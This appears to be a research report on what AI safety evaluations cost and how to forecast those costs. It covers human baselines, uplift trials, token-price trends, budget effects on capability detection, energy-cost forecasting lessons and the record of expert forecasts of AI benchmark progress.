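Human baselines take a lot of skilled time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizons, drew on about 460 attempts by professionals in software, machine learning and security. The professionals worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents, earned bonuses for success and speed, and had their screens and voices recorded to prevent cheating. Only 286 of the attempts were usable. Some of the others were on tasks outside the study, but many failed or had problems such as the use of banned AI tools, and an evaluator has to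 pay for those too.

Hugging Face estimates that the computing for one pass by an AI agent through RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skill, costs $140 to $840. The human baseline consisted of 71 expert attempts at tasks with an eight-hour limit, or up to 568 hours of work. At an assumed $100 an hour, 568 hours would cost about $57,000, as much as the computing for about 68 passes at $840 each. The baseline is still good value if dozens of models are compared with it.

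Uplift trials are the most expensive safety tests with a published price. In the largest public trial in a biology laboratory, the research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to AI models as well as the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a secure laboratory. Participants had to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a harmless virus, working out for themselves which materials to use. METR, which had a researcher on the study, gives the cost as $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. Setting up the trial also took four people more than a year.

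Even at that price, the main result was imprecise. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter of what it would be without AI to raising it 2.6-fold. Halving that uncertainty would take roughly four times as many people. Hong and colleagues got more information by recording how far each participant progressed, which costs much less than recruiting hundreds more people. Those data suggested a modest benefit from AI.

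METR says most of the cost is fixed and that adding another model is easy once the participants are there. This holds when researchers test several models together, as in this trial, where participants could switch between three companies' models. It is less convincing for a model released the following year, because the original participants are no longer novices after up to 156 hours in the laboratory, and testing the new model alone would require new ones. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, which would cost $3.8 million annually for one type of risk at the first trial's price, though experience should make later trials cheaper. METR considers the shortage of people who can organise them a bigger obstacle than money.

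### Why prices fall while bills rise

Running a model at a given level of ability gets cheaper every year, but running the best available model often gets more expensive. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured both trends. They collected old price lists for April 2024 to November 2025, multiplied each model's prices by the number of tokens it had used on a benchmark, and estimated how the cost of a given score changed over time. For models that offered the best value when they came out, the results were:

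| Benchmark | Yearly fall in the price of a given score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The interval for software repairs includes values below 1, which would mean that prices rose. This test is the most like a safety evaluation of an agent of the three, so it is unclear how well the trend applies to such evaluations. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly fall in prices to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

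Over the same period, the cost of running whichever model held the record on each benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Newer models are often larger and generate far more text while they reason. If the price per token falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes 100 times as many tokens, the total cost rises tenfold. This trend is based on only five to seven record-holders per benchmark, and some of the increases started from a cost of cents or a few dollars, so it would be rash to assume that an 18-fold annual rise will continue for several years.

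If a test costs $1,000 on today's best model, then at these rates testing a model of the same ability will cost $100 to $200 in a year, while testing the new best model will cost $3,000 to $18,000. Computing bills will therefore fall for evaluators who mainly check whether cheaper models have gained a known dangerous ability, and rise for those who test each new best model.

Cottier's *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* estimates that prices fall between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues get lower figures partly because they count how many tokens each model uses, while the earlier work compared prices per token. Their method is better for estimating the cost of a test, since an evaluator pays for all the tokens. Cottier thinks that thorough, timely evaluation of new models might cost millions of dollars a year. A good reason to pay this, he argues,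 is that expensive tests of the newest model give early warning of capabilities that only a few customers can afford today but that will soon be cheap and widely available.

### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

Evaluators have found ways to make static tests, in which a model answers each question once, much cheaper. HELM, a collection of language-model tests from 2022, cost up to $10,926 in fees for one model. Later researchers cut the computation it required by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Others estimated scores on the knowledge test MMLU from 100 of its 14,000 questions, with an error of about 2%. This works because many of the questions provide the same information about a model.

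Agent tests are much smaller, typically 50 to 300 tasks, so a 100-fold reduction would leave three at most. An agent that solves one task often fails a similar one, and changing the scaffold can change which tasks it solves. Each remaining task would still require a long run.

Ndzomga's method cuts the number of tasks by 44% to 70%, which Hugging Face puts at roughly a 2- to 3.5-fold reduction. It keeps only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. The information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction of agents that solve it. This is 0.25 when half succeed and about 0.01 when 1% do. The selected tasks ranked agents almost as the full benchmarks did, with average rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.95, but they were worse at predicting actual scores. Even with the best selection method for each benchmark, the share of score variation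 that a subset could explain fell from 90% to 65% when the new agent used an unfamiliar scaffold.

That weakness matters more for safety evaluations than for leaderboards. A safety evaluator usually wants to know whether a system can do something dangerous, which its rank among other systems doesn't show. The filter also removes any task that no earlier agent could solve, even though the first success on such a task may be the most important result of the evaluation. Ndzomga advises against using the method for claims about absolute capability.

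Another approach is to stop a run once its outcome looks clear. In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained two small programs on the records of earlier agents, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. If either is confident enough, it ends the run and records its prediction as the result. On three agent benchmarks, this saved 13% to 26% of the steps, and 89% to 97% of the predictions were correct. If the savings multiplied, an evaluator who dropped 70% of the tasks and 26% of the remaining steps would do 22% of the original work. But this method could also miss the successes a safety test is meant to detect, because it may record a failure for an agent that would have succeeded 30 million tokens later.

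Sharing records of finished runs would save money without weakening the tests. Hugging Face notes that developers, academics and auditors often pay separately to run the same models on the same benchmarks. For safety tests, evaluators would have to share the records privately, because attackers could learn from published ones, or the records could end up in the next model's training data.

### Institutional budgets and who pays

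Government testing bodies spend far more on staff than on computing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has about $15 million for the 2026 financial year, including part of a temporary loan. The Washington think tank IFP estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the government has asked of it, or $26 million for a limited version of that work. The administration requested $27 million for 2027. The $84 million includes $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards and $13.7 million for running evaluations and monitoring the field. Much of the rest is for support staff, outside contracts and work with industry and other countries.

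IFP assumes that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, enough to pay for 35,000 of AISI's average cyber runs. It sets computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or about $6 million of the $84 million. IFP wants CAISI to grow, and it consulted evaluation organisations that might win some of the contracts. But even if its total is too high, salaries would still be the largest item.

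IFP also calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the UK's spending on AISI as a share of the government budget. This figure is a poor guide to the cost of testing, because testing a model costs the same in a large country as in a small one.

Outside audits would add to these costs. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for a basic audit that lasts from several weeks to a few months and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. An audit in which the auditor gathers direct evidence over several months might cost $1 million or more. Continuous access with specialised technical checks could cost several million dollars a year. They call these estimates very uncertain, and no official figure for a mandatory audit supports them. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems,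 so they know the work but could also benefit if audits became common.

Protecting secrets adds to the cost of an audit. Auditors may need to work at the company's offices, use monitored devices, or use a sealed computing environment to test a version of the model without its safeguards. The company can reuse these arrangements, so its first audit will probably cost more than later ones of the same depth.

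*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the documents developers publish about new models, and found that developers carried out 68% of them internally. A small number of philanthropic, corporate and government sources fund most of the outside work, and some outside evaluators receive money from the developers whose models they help test. Because the figures count each evaluation equally, whether it is a $50 test or a $1.9 million trial, they don't show what share of the money each group pays.

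Developers also contribute access, which outside evaluators can't always buy. Los Alamos National Laboratory used its own research funds for a pilot uplift study, but *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI provided access to its models. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a new model before its release, when they used to get weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these limits to companies granting access voluntarily, which means evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. More money would not remove that constraint, and an evaluator may sometimes spend little only because the developer allowed too little time for a larger test.

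## How the future cost of safety evaluations can be forecast

No published study appears to have asked a structured panel of experts to forecast the cost of safety evaluations. The closest is SaferAI's work, in which Murray and colleagues used the IDEA protocol to estimate the damage from misusing AI, not the cost of testing it. Cottier's figure of millions of dollars a year for thorough testing is one researcher's informal estimate. A forecaster therefore has to build a forecast from parts made for other purposes. The worked forecast below shows how the parts fit together, but its dollar amounts are invented, so its total is not an estimate of the real cost.

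### What a test costs as its tasks get longer

The central part of the forecast is an estimate of how the cost of a run (one attempt by an AI system at one task) depends on the length of the task. *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) estimates this for each AI system from METR's time-horizon data, measuring a task's length by the time a skilled person needs and allowing for the lower cost of failed runs. A task that takes a person twice as long typically costs about twice as much to run, which is plausible because longer tasks need more tokens.

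Bova measures a task's difficulty, *x*, as the base-2 logarithm of the number of seconds a person needs to complete it. A task of 1,024 seconds, or about 17 minutes, has a difficulty of 10, and a task of about 34 minutes has a difficulty of 11. If the cost of a run doubles with every *d* units of difficulty, a run at difficulty *x* costs 2^(*x*/*d*) times as much as a run on a one-second task. Bova estimates that *d* is about 1.

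Bova's "gold standard" test covers everything from tasks the system solves 90% of the time, at difficulty *b*, to tasks it solves 10% of the time, at difficulty *u*. With *r* runs for each unit of difficulty, the total cost is

*C* = *r* × *d* × (2^(*u*/*d*) − 2^(*b*/*d*)) / ln 2.

Suppose a system solves 90% of tasks that take a person 4 minutes, half of those that take 34 minutes, and 10% of those that take 4.6 hours. Then *b* is 8 and *u* is 14, and with *r* = 10 the test has 60 runs. The ten hardest runs account for half the total cost.

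When the system's time horizon doubles, both ends of the test move up by one unit, and with *d* = 1 the total cost doubles. Bova used the seven-month doubling time from METR's first study. At that rate, a full test would become 3.3 times as expensive each year, not counting any fall in prices. With a doubling time of four months, which is closer to recent estimates, the cost would grow eightfold each year.

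AISI has since published a partial check on *d*. For 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks, it compared human time with the fewest tokens any AI system needed to succeed. Tokens rose in proportion to human time raised to a power of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A power of 1.0 matches Bova's estimate. With a power of 0.7, an eightfold rise in task length raises the cost only 4.3-fold. Most of these tasks came from METR, so the two estimates are not independent.

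AISI's own rounded examples suggest a steeper relationship. AISI gives thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week of work. A forty-hour week is 2,400 times as long as a minute. If "thousands" means fewer than 10,000, the tokens rise at least 100,000-fold, which implies a power of about 1.5. At that power, tasks eight times as long would cost 23 times as much. The fitted range may be too low because it includes only tasks that some system solved, but *d* is uncertain in both directions. The rule may also fail outside software and hacking, since extra computing stopped helping within the usual budget on a set of medical conversations.

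Evaluators' choices can affect the cost of a test more than any trend. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 10 million tokens per attempt on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for which published tests typically allow 1 million. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it allowed 5 million instead of the typical 64,000. It also ran each task five times under each of two conditions. The higher limits alone multiply the maximum cost by 10 on FrontierMath and by 78 on Humanity's Last Exam. An analyst therefore has to specify the token limit and the number of repeats before asking anyone what a test will cost.

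### How a tight budget delays detection

Bova built the model to find out what happens when evaluators can't afford the full test. He assumes that they drop the most difficult tasks first, which saves the most money per task. With a budget *R*, the hardest task they can afford has a difficulty of

*d* × log₂(*R* × ln 2 / (*r* × *d*) + 2^(*b*/*d*)).

In the example above, the full budget pays for tasks of up to 4.6 hours, and half of it pays for tasks of up to 2.3 hours. A tenth of the full budget pays for tasks of up to 31 minutes, which is less than the system's time horizon.

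Bova then simulated tests every three months from 2025 to 2030 and recorded when evaluators would notice that a system had reached a 50% time horizon of 2²⁰ seconds. That is about 12 days, which Bova rounds to two weeks. But METR measures task length in working time, so the threshold is 291 hours of work, or about seven full-time weeks. A system with a 16-hour horizon needs 4.2 more doublings to reach it, which take 29 months at Bova's rate, or 17 months if each doubling takes four months.

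He compared two ways of judging the results. With METR's logistic estimator, evaluators fit an S-shaped curve to the successes and failures, then find the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, even if none of their tasks is that long. In the simulations, evaluators using this method detected the threshold on time despite large budget cuts.

The other method imitates the usual practice of reporting the percentage of tasks solved. Evaluators give harder levels more weight, add up the success rates, and raise the alarm when the total passes a fixed score. Suppose a test has five levels worth 1 to 5 points, and the alarm is set at 9. If evaluators drop the top two levels to save money, the maximum score is 6, so even a perfect system can't trigger the alarm. In Bova's simulations, budget cuts delayed detection under this method and made evaluators increasingly likely to miss the threshold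 entirely. His measure of the delay understates the problem because it excludes the simulations in which they missed it. However, he kept the alarm at the same score after the cuts, and sensible evaluators might lower it.

METR's estimator would probably do worse in practice than in the simulation. Bova generated the successes and failures from the same kind of curve that the estimator fits, and he gave every system the same slope, although slopes varied considerably in the real data. Suppose a system solves 90% of hour-long tasks and the test contains nothing longer. Its 50% time horizon is about 9 hours if the logarithm of its odds of success falls by 0.7 with each doubling of task length, but about 21 hours if it falls by 0.5. Evaluators who have dropped the long tasks have little evidence about which slope is right.

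They may also save money by keeping every task and lowering the token limit. AISI found that the longest tasks then run out of tokens first, so the fitted curve includes failures that a higher limit would have prevented. A lower limit cut the best systems' estimated 80% horizon from about 14 hours to 2. That hides 2.8 doublings, or about 11 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. This gap may also be growing, because the trend among models from the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

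The model builds on *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, in which Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) outline how a cautious government might respond to such delays. If new systems appear safe but testing has been limited and minor concerns are starting to emerge, they advise the government to assume that the tests are lagging behind and to invest heavily in testing, aiming beyond the problems already reported.

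### A one-year forecast with invented inputs

Bova's formula covers only the cost of computing, and he suggests adding staff budgets and research time. Suppose an evaluator now spends $5 million a year, made up of $1 million on runs, $3 million on staff and $1 million on human baselines. The illustrative inputs for the next year are:

| Input | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in task length | 8-fold | 3.3- to 16-fold |
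| Price per unit of work, compared with now | 0.5 | 0.25 to 1 |
| Spending on staff | $4.5 million | treated as certain |
| Spending on human baselines | $1.5 million | treated as certain |

A unit of work here is one hour of the time a person would need for the task. The interval for task length corresponds to doubling times between three and seven months.

At the medians, the runs cost $1 million × 8 × 0.5, or $4 million. Staff and baselines together grow from $4 million to $6 million, so the total doubles to $10 million, and runs rise from 20% of it to 40%. If length and price vary independently and follow lognormal curves, the 90% range for the cost of runs is $1.4 million to $11 million, and their share of the total could be anywhere from 19% to 66%. (A lognormal curve can't match all three figures for task length exactly. With a median of 8 and the same spread, it runs from 3.6 to 17.6.)

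The assumption about human baselines is doubtful, because their cost tends to grow with task length. If the number of attempts and the hourly pay stay the same, baselines for tasks eight times as long cost $8 million. At the median inputs, the total is then $16.5 million. Baselines make up nearly half of that, and runs make up 24%, hardly more than today.

The drivers may also be correlated. The systems that can attempt the longest tasks may be the largest and most expensive to run, in which case task length and price rise together. The results of the four combinations are approximately:

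| Baseline costs | Correlation of length and price | Median total | 90% range | Chance of exceeding $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow 1.5-fold | 0 | $10 million | $7 million to $17 million | 2% |
| Grow 1.5-fold | 0.5 | $10 million | $7 million to $20 million | 5% |
| Grow with task length | 0 | $17 million | $10 million to $32 million | 32% |
| Grow with task length | 0.5 | $17 million | $9 million to $36 million | 33% |

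Linking baselines to task length matters far more here than the correlation. It raises the median and makes two of the three budget items depend on the same uncertain quantity. The same problem arises in energy research, where *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, reports that defensible models with the same learning rate can give materially different costs. The correlation could also be negative if rapid progress brings both longer tasks and cheaper computing. At −0.5, the range for runs alone narrows to between $1.9 million and $8.4 million.

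The price input is probably too optimistic. Its invented interval gives only a 5% chance that the cost of doing the same work with a newer model will rise at all. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 3- to 18-fold yearly rise in that cost for record-holding models on benchmarks whose tasks stayed the same length. The fourfold rise in the cost of runs falls within that range, but it also includes the effect of longer tasks. If the cost of the same work tripled while tasks became eight times as long, the runs would cost $24 million.

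The evaluator could also keep the budget for runs at $1 million, which would pay for a quarter of the full test. A year later, the full test for the system in the earlier example would cover tasks of up to 36 hours, but $1 million would cover only those of up to about 9.5 hours.

### Whether computing will outgrow staff

The philosopher Toby Ord, who has analysed what AI agents cost to run, thinks the amount of computing useful for safety evaluations is probably growing faster than evaluators can sustainably add staff, though he holds this view loosely. He found only weak evidence of a noisy cost trend in METR's data, and suspects that METR is more exposed to rising computing costs than safety evaluators are, because it deliberately measures ever-longer tasks. He also expects developers to rely less on long reasoning, because they can supply only so much computing and customers can afford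 only so much.

Ord is referring to the amount of computing, which can grow faster than staff without taking a larger share of the budget. In the worked example, AI systems do eight times as much work for four times the money. If baselines grow with task length, computing grows much faster than staff but still takes only about a quarter of the budget, because so much more money goes to the people who attempt the tasks. Whether computing becomes the main expense therefore depends largely on whether evaluators keep timing people on long tasks, which an expert on chip prices may not know.

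### How well experts have forecast energy costs

Energy is a useful test of expert cost forecasts because analysts have run many elicitations on it and can now compare some of them with actual costs. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compares elicited forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies with the actual costs and with forecasts from simple models that used only earlier data. Some models applied Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Others applied Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

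The models forecast costs better than the experts did. According to a summary by one of the research institutes involved, CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the models' 5% to 95% ranges were much more likely to contain the true cost, and their medians were closer for five of the six technologies. Both methods' medians were above the actual 2019 cost for five technologies. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models are always better, because they compared only a few technologies over at most ten years, and the same government policies and market changes affected most of them. For 2030, the experts' ranges are again generally narrower than the models'.

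Wind power is a more detailed example of how expert forecasts can go wrong. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2015 survey in which 163 experts gave a median cost for each future year, with low-cost and high-cost cases at their 10% and 90% quantiles. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) compares those forecasts with actual costs. Between 2014 and 2019, the average cost of electricity over a project's life fell by 28% to 36% for onshore wind farms and by 28% to 49% for offshore ones. Both declines were far greater than in the median expert's low-cost case.

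Wiser and colleagues had asked the experts to ignore changes in interest rates and materials prices, but for wind on land these explain only about 5 percentage points of the cost. Governments had also begun to award contracts by auction, which put pressure on prices. The experts had identified the right driver when they named larger turbines as the most important source of savings, but they underestimated how fast turbines would grow. By 2019, less than a third of the way to 2030, turbines had already achieved nearly half of the growth the experts expected by that year. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) acknowledges that these explanations are partly speculation.

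Extending the trend would not have helped. On land, costs had historically fallen by 10% to 20% with each doubling of capacity, but from 2014 to 2019 they fell by 35% to 46%. At sea, costs had been rising since 2000, so a trend line would have predicted further rises, whereas the experts correctly predicted that costs would start to fall. This is an advantage over extrapolation, but it doesn't widen the experts' ranges.

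The more accurate experts tended to know the whole industry instead of one component, or to know several regions, and they gave wider ranges below their medians. The type of organisation an expert worked for made no measurable difference to accuracy, which is mildly reassuring for a panel on evaluation costs, where many experts will have a financial interest. But wind specialists were too pessimistic about their own industry, so an analyst can't safely guess the direction of a bias from someone's employer.

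### What carries over to evaluation costs

The record of energy forecasts supports starting from measured trends when forecasting the price of computing and the length of tasks. There is hardly any past data on the cost of staff and baselines, so the analyst has to rely on experts for those.

The energy experts were forecasting the price of a fixed product, a unit of electricity, whereas evaluators buy a product that becomes more demanding every year. If evaluation experts also underestimate progress, they will underestimate the length of tasks and overestimate the price of computing. These errors have opposite effects on the forecast cost of runs. Suppose tasks in fact become 16 times as long and the price per unit of computing falls to a quarter. The runs then cost $4 million, as in the worked example, so someone who checked only the computing bill would find no error in the forecast. But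 baselines that grow with task length cost $16 million instead of $8 million, which brings the total to $24.5 million, about 50% more than forecast.

The analyst should also distrust narrow ranges and rerun the simulation with wider inputs. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) notes that the true values in past technology forecasts fell outside the experts' ranges too often. If the intervals for length and price are twice as wide on a logarithmic scale, the range for the cost of runs in the worked example grows from $1.4–11 million to $0.5–33 million. Before signing a three-year contract, an evaluator should check whether its plans would still work across the wider range.

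Another approach is to ask experts about a technology's characteristics instead of its costs. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each installation has to be customised. The analyst then looks up how quickly costs have fallen for similar technologies. In a check against solar and wind power, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. Evaluators could likewise rate how much of a test they must redesign for each model and how much of the grading needs a person. They would still need a record of how costs have changed for different kinds of test, and nobody has compiled one.

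### Questions for a panel

The 2015 wind survey offered experts a default figure for current costs, which may have anchored them. In 2020, Wiser and colleagues required each expert to estimate the current cost first, and asked separately about five components of it. A panel on evaluation costs could follow the same design. The analyst would choose one developer willing to open its accounts, describe the tests it ran on its latest flagship model, and ask for 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles:

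1. How much will the developer spend on safety evaluations in the next twelve months, in total?
2. How much did it spend in the past twelve months on runs, staff, human baselines and everything else?
3. In twelve months, how long will the median task in its hacking tests take a skilled person, as a multiple of today's figure?
4. What will a run on its newest model cost, per hour that the task would take a person, at today's token limit?
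5. How many runs will it make during the year, and by what factor will it change the token limit?
6. For what percentage of tasks longer than eight hours will it pay people to make an attempt? How many attempts will it buy per task, and at what hourly rate?
7. How many full-time staff will work on the evaluations, and what will each cost, including overheads?
8. Suppose that tasks become 16 times as long. What are your new medians for questions 4 to 7? What if they become only 3.3 times as long?

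The direct estimate comes first to avoid anchoring. Unlike the wind experts, the panel should account for interest rates, chip shortages and anything else that changes the bill, because the evaluator has to pay it whatever the cause.

Few people will be able to answer all eight questions. Jackson and colleagues describe a general shortage of experts who understand both AI development and a particular area of risk, and here the panel also needs to know about contractors' pay. Murray and colleagues nevertheless kept the same experts throughout each model, because estimating one quantity often helped them with the next. A reasonable compromise is to have everyone answer questions 1 to 3 and 8, and let people skip components they know nothing about.

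It may be worth paying to question experts in person. Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini found in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence* that energy experts gave wider ranges in person than online. Wider ranges are not always better, but the wind experts, who were surveyed online, gave ranges that were too narrow.

The panel should repeat the exercise every year. In 2020, wind experts predicted percentage declines in cost similar to those in 2015, but from a much lower starting point, so their forecasts for 2050 were about half the earlier ones. A five-year-old forecast of evaluation costs would probably be even less useful. After twelve months, the analyst could score the answers to questions 1 and 3 to 7 against the developer's accounts and use the scores to weight the experts in the next round.

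## How expert forecasts of AI have turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast of when AI will outperform people at every task, but researchers have scored shorter-range forecasts, such as predictions of benchmark results one to three years ahead. Forecasters have mostly underestimated progress on tests of capability. Outside such tests, they have overestimated some of AI's effects and underestimated others.

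### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, with 169 superforecasters and experts answering questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines*, the participants deliberated in four stages. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accuracy on short-term questions was correlated with any particular view of long-term risks.

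The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had resolved by mid-2025. A companion post, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability that each group assigned to four AI outcomes:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
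|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Better language models raised all four results, so the outcomes were closely related. If they had been independent, their joint probability would have been about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. If they could only occur together, it could be as high as the lowest figure in each column, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The superforecasters still look too pessimistic, but these results are much weaker evidence of that than four independent surprises would be.

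The tournament's forecasts of spending on the largest training run are harder to score, because developers rarely publish what a run costs. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* gives the superforecasters' forecast for 2024 as $35 million. That was probably too low, since Epoch estimated that spending had already reached $60 million a year earlier.

Across all 38 questions, experts answering in their own field were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse and would have placed around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, a much larger gain than choosing between experts and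 superforecasters could have given.

### Wrong medians and narrow ranges

A forecaster's median can be far from the actual outcome even when the forecaster's range includes that outcome. In that case, the median was wrong, but the forecaster had warned readers how uncertain it was. If the outcome falls far outside the range, readers who relied on the range had no such warning.

If the tournament percentages are the chances each group gave to a result at least as good as the actual one, any figure above 5% means the result fell below that group's 95% quantile. By that test, the experts' 90% ranges contained all four outcomes, and the superforecasters' ranges contained all but the Olympiad result. Both groups' medians were much too low, but their ranges were not obviously too narrow.

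An earlier contest produced worse ranges. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. They predicted the best score that any AI system would have reached on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared the first year's forecasts with the results:

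| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' combined distribution, so both the medians and the ranges were wrong. The other two results were less extreme. The forecasters slightly overestimated performance on the altered images, which test robustness rather than raw capability.

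The MATH score of 50.3% came from a language model called Minerva, which its developers published on the day the forecasts resolved. The previous record was about 7%. If the contest had ended a day earlier, the same forecasters would have overestimated progress by about 6 points instead of underestimating it by 38. Their mistake was to give hardly any probability to such a jump. One reader pointed out a precedent in LAMBADA, a language benchmark on which scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's publication.

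Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, complained about the limit in his notes on MMLU. He later thought there was a 40% chance that his 90% range would have contained the MMLU result without it. The limit didn't cause his error on MATH, where he had not used the widest range available. He thought the MATH result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

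Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, which could enter any distribution. Samotsvety gave roughly a 75% chance that the best score in 2026 would be below 50.3%, the score Minerva reached in 2022.

Forecasters did better in a survey of expectations for 2025 run by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. The 421 respondents were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They could add an 80% range to each answer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, reports these results:

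| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
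| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

About 77% of the 906 valid ranges contained the outcome, close to the intended 80%. The median forecast for Cybench was 20 points too low, but most people's ranges were wide enough to contain the outcome. For revenue, however, the median was little more than half the true value, and over two fifths of the ranges missed it. The starting figure for revenue was partly out of date, and a better one was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but tripling even the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion.

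These are the best ranges in the record, but they are less impressive than they seem because the 906 successes and failures cover only seven outcomes. Also, fewer than half of the people who answered each question gave a valid range, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

### Experts, superforecasters and simple rules

After the Hypermind contest's first year, Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares them with other groups' forecasts. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score, from GPT-4, was at his 66th. Metaculus users, who had made very similar forecasts on the same day, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters had an extra month of information, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their distribution. Steinhardt had publicly called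 their median too low when it was 72.5%, because he thought combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%.

The tournament had asked about 2024 instead of 2023, so Steinhardt could compare its participants with the others only indirectly. He took the 95% quantiles that each group had given for 2024 and looked up how likely Metaculus users, with a year of extra information, thought it was that the true score would exceed them:

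| 95% quantile set by | Chance of exceeding it on MATH | Chance of exceeding it on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| AI experts | 15% | 30% |

Ideally, all four figures would be about 5%. Steinhardt ranked the experts above the superforecasters and put Hypermind last. The experts also outperformed the superforecasters in the tournament's later results, perhaps partly because they kept up with the news. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95% quantile for MATH in 2024 was only 55%, because they had not taken account of Minerva. One participant left the MMLU question unanswered because he had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did.

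The experts' medians were better than their ranges. Their median forecast for the 2024 MATH score was 80%, almost identical to Steinhardt's 80.7%, but their 95% quantile was 95%, while his was 97.5%. Metaculus users thought the score had a 15% chance of exceeding 95% and a 7% chance of exceeding 97.5%.

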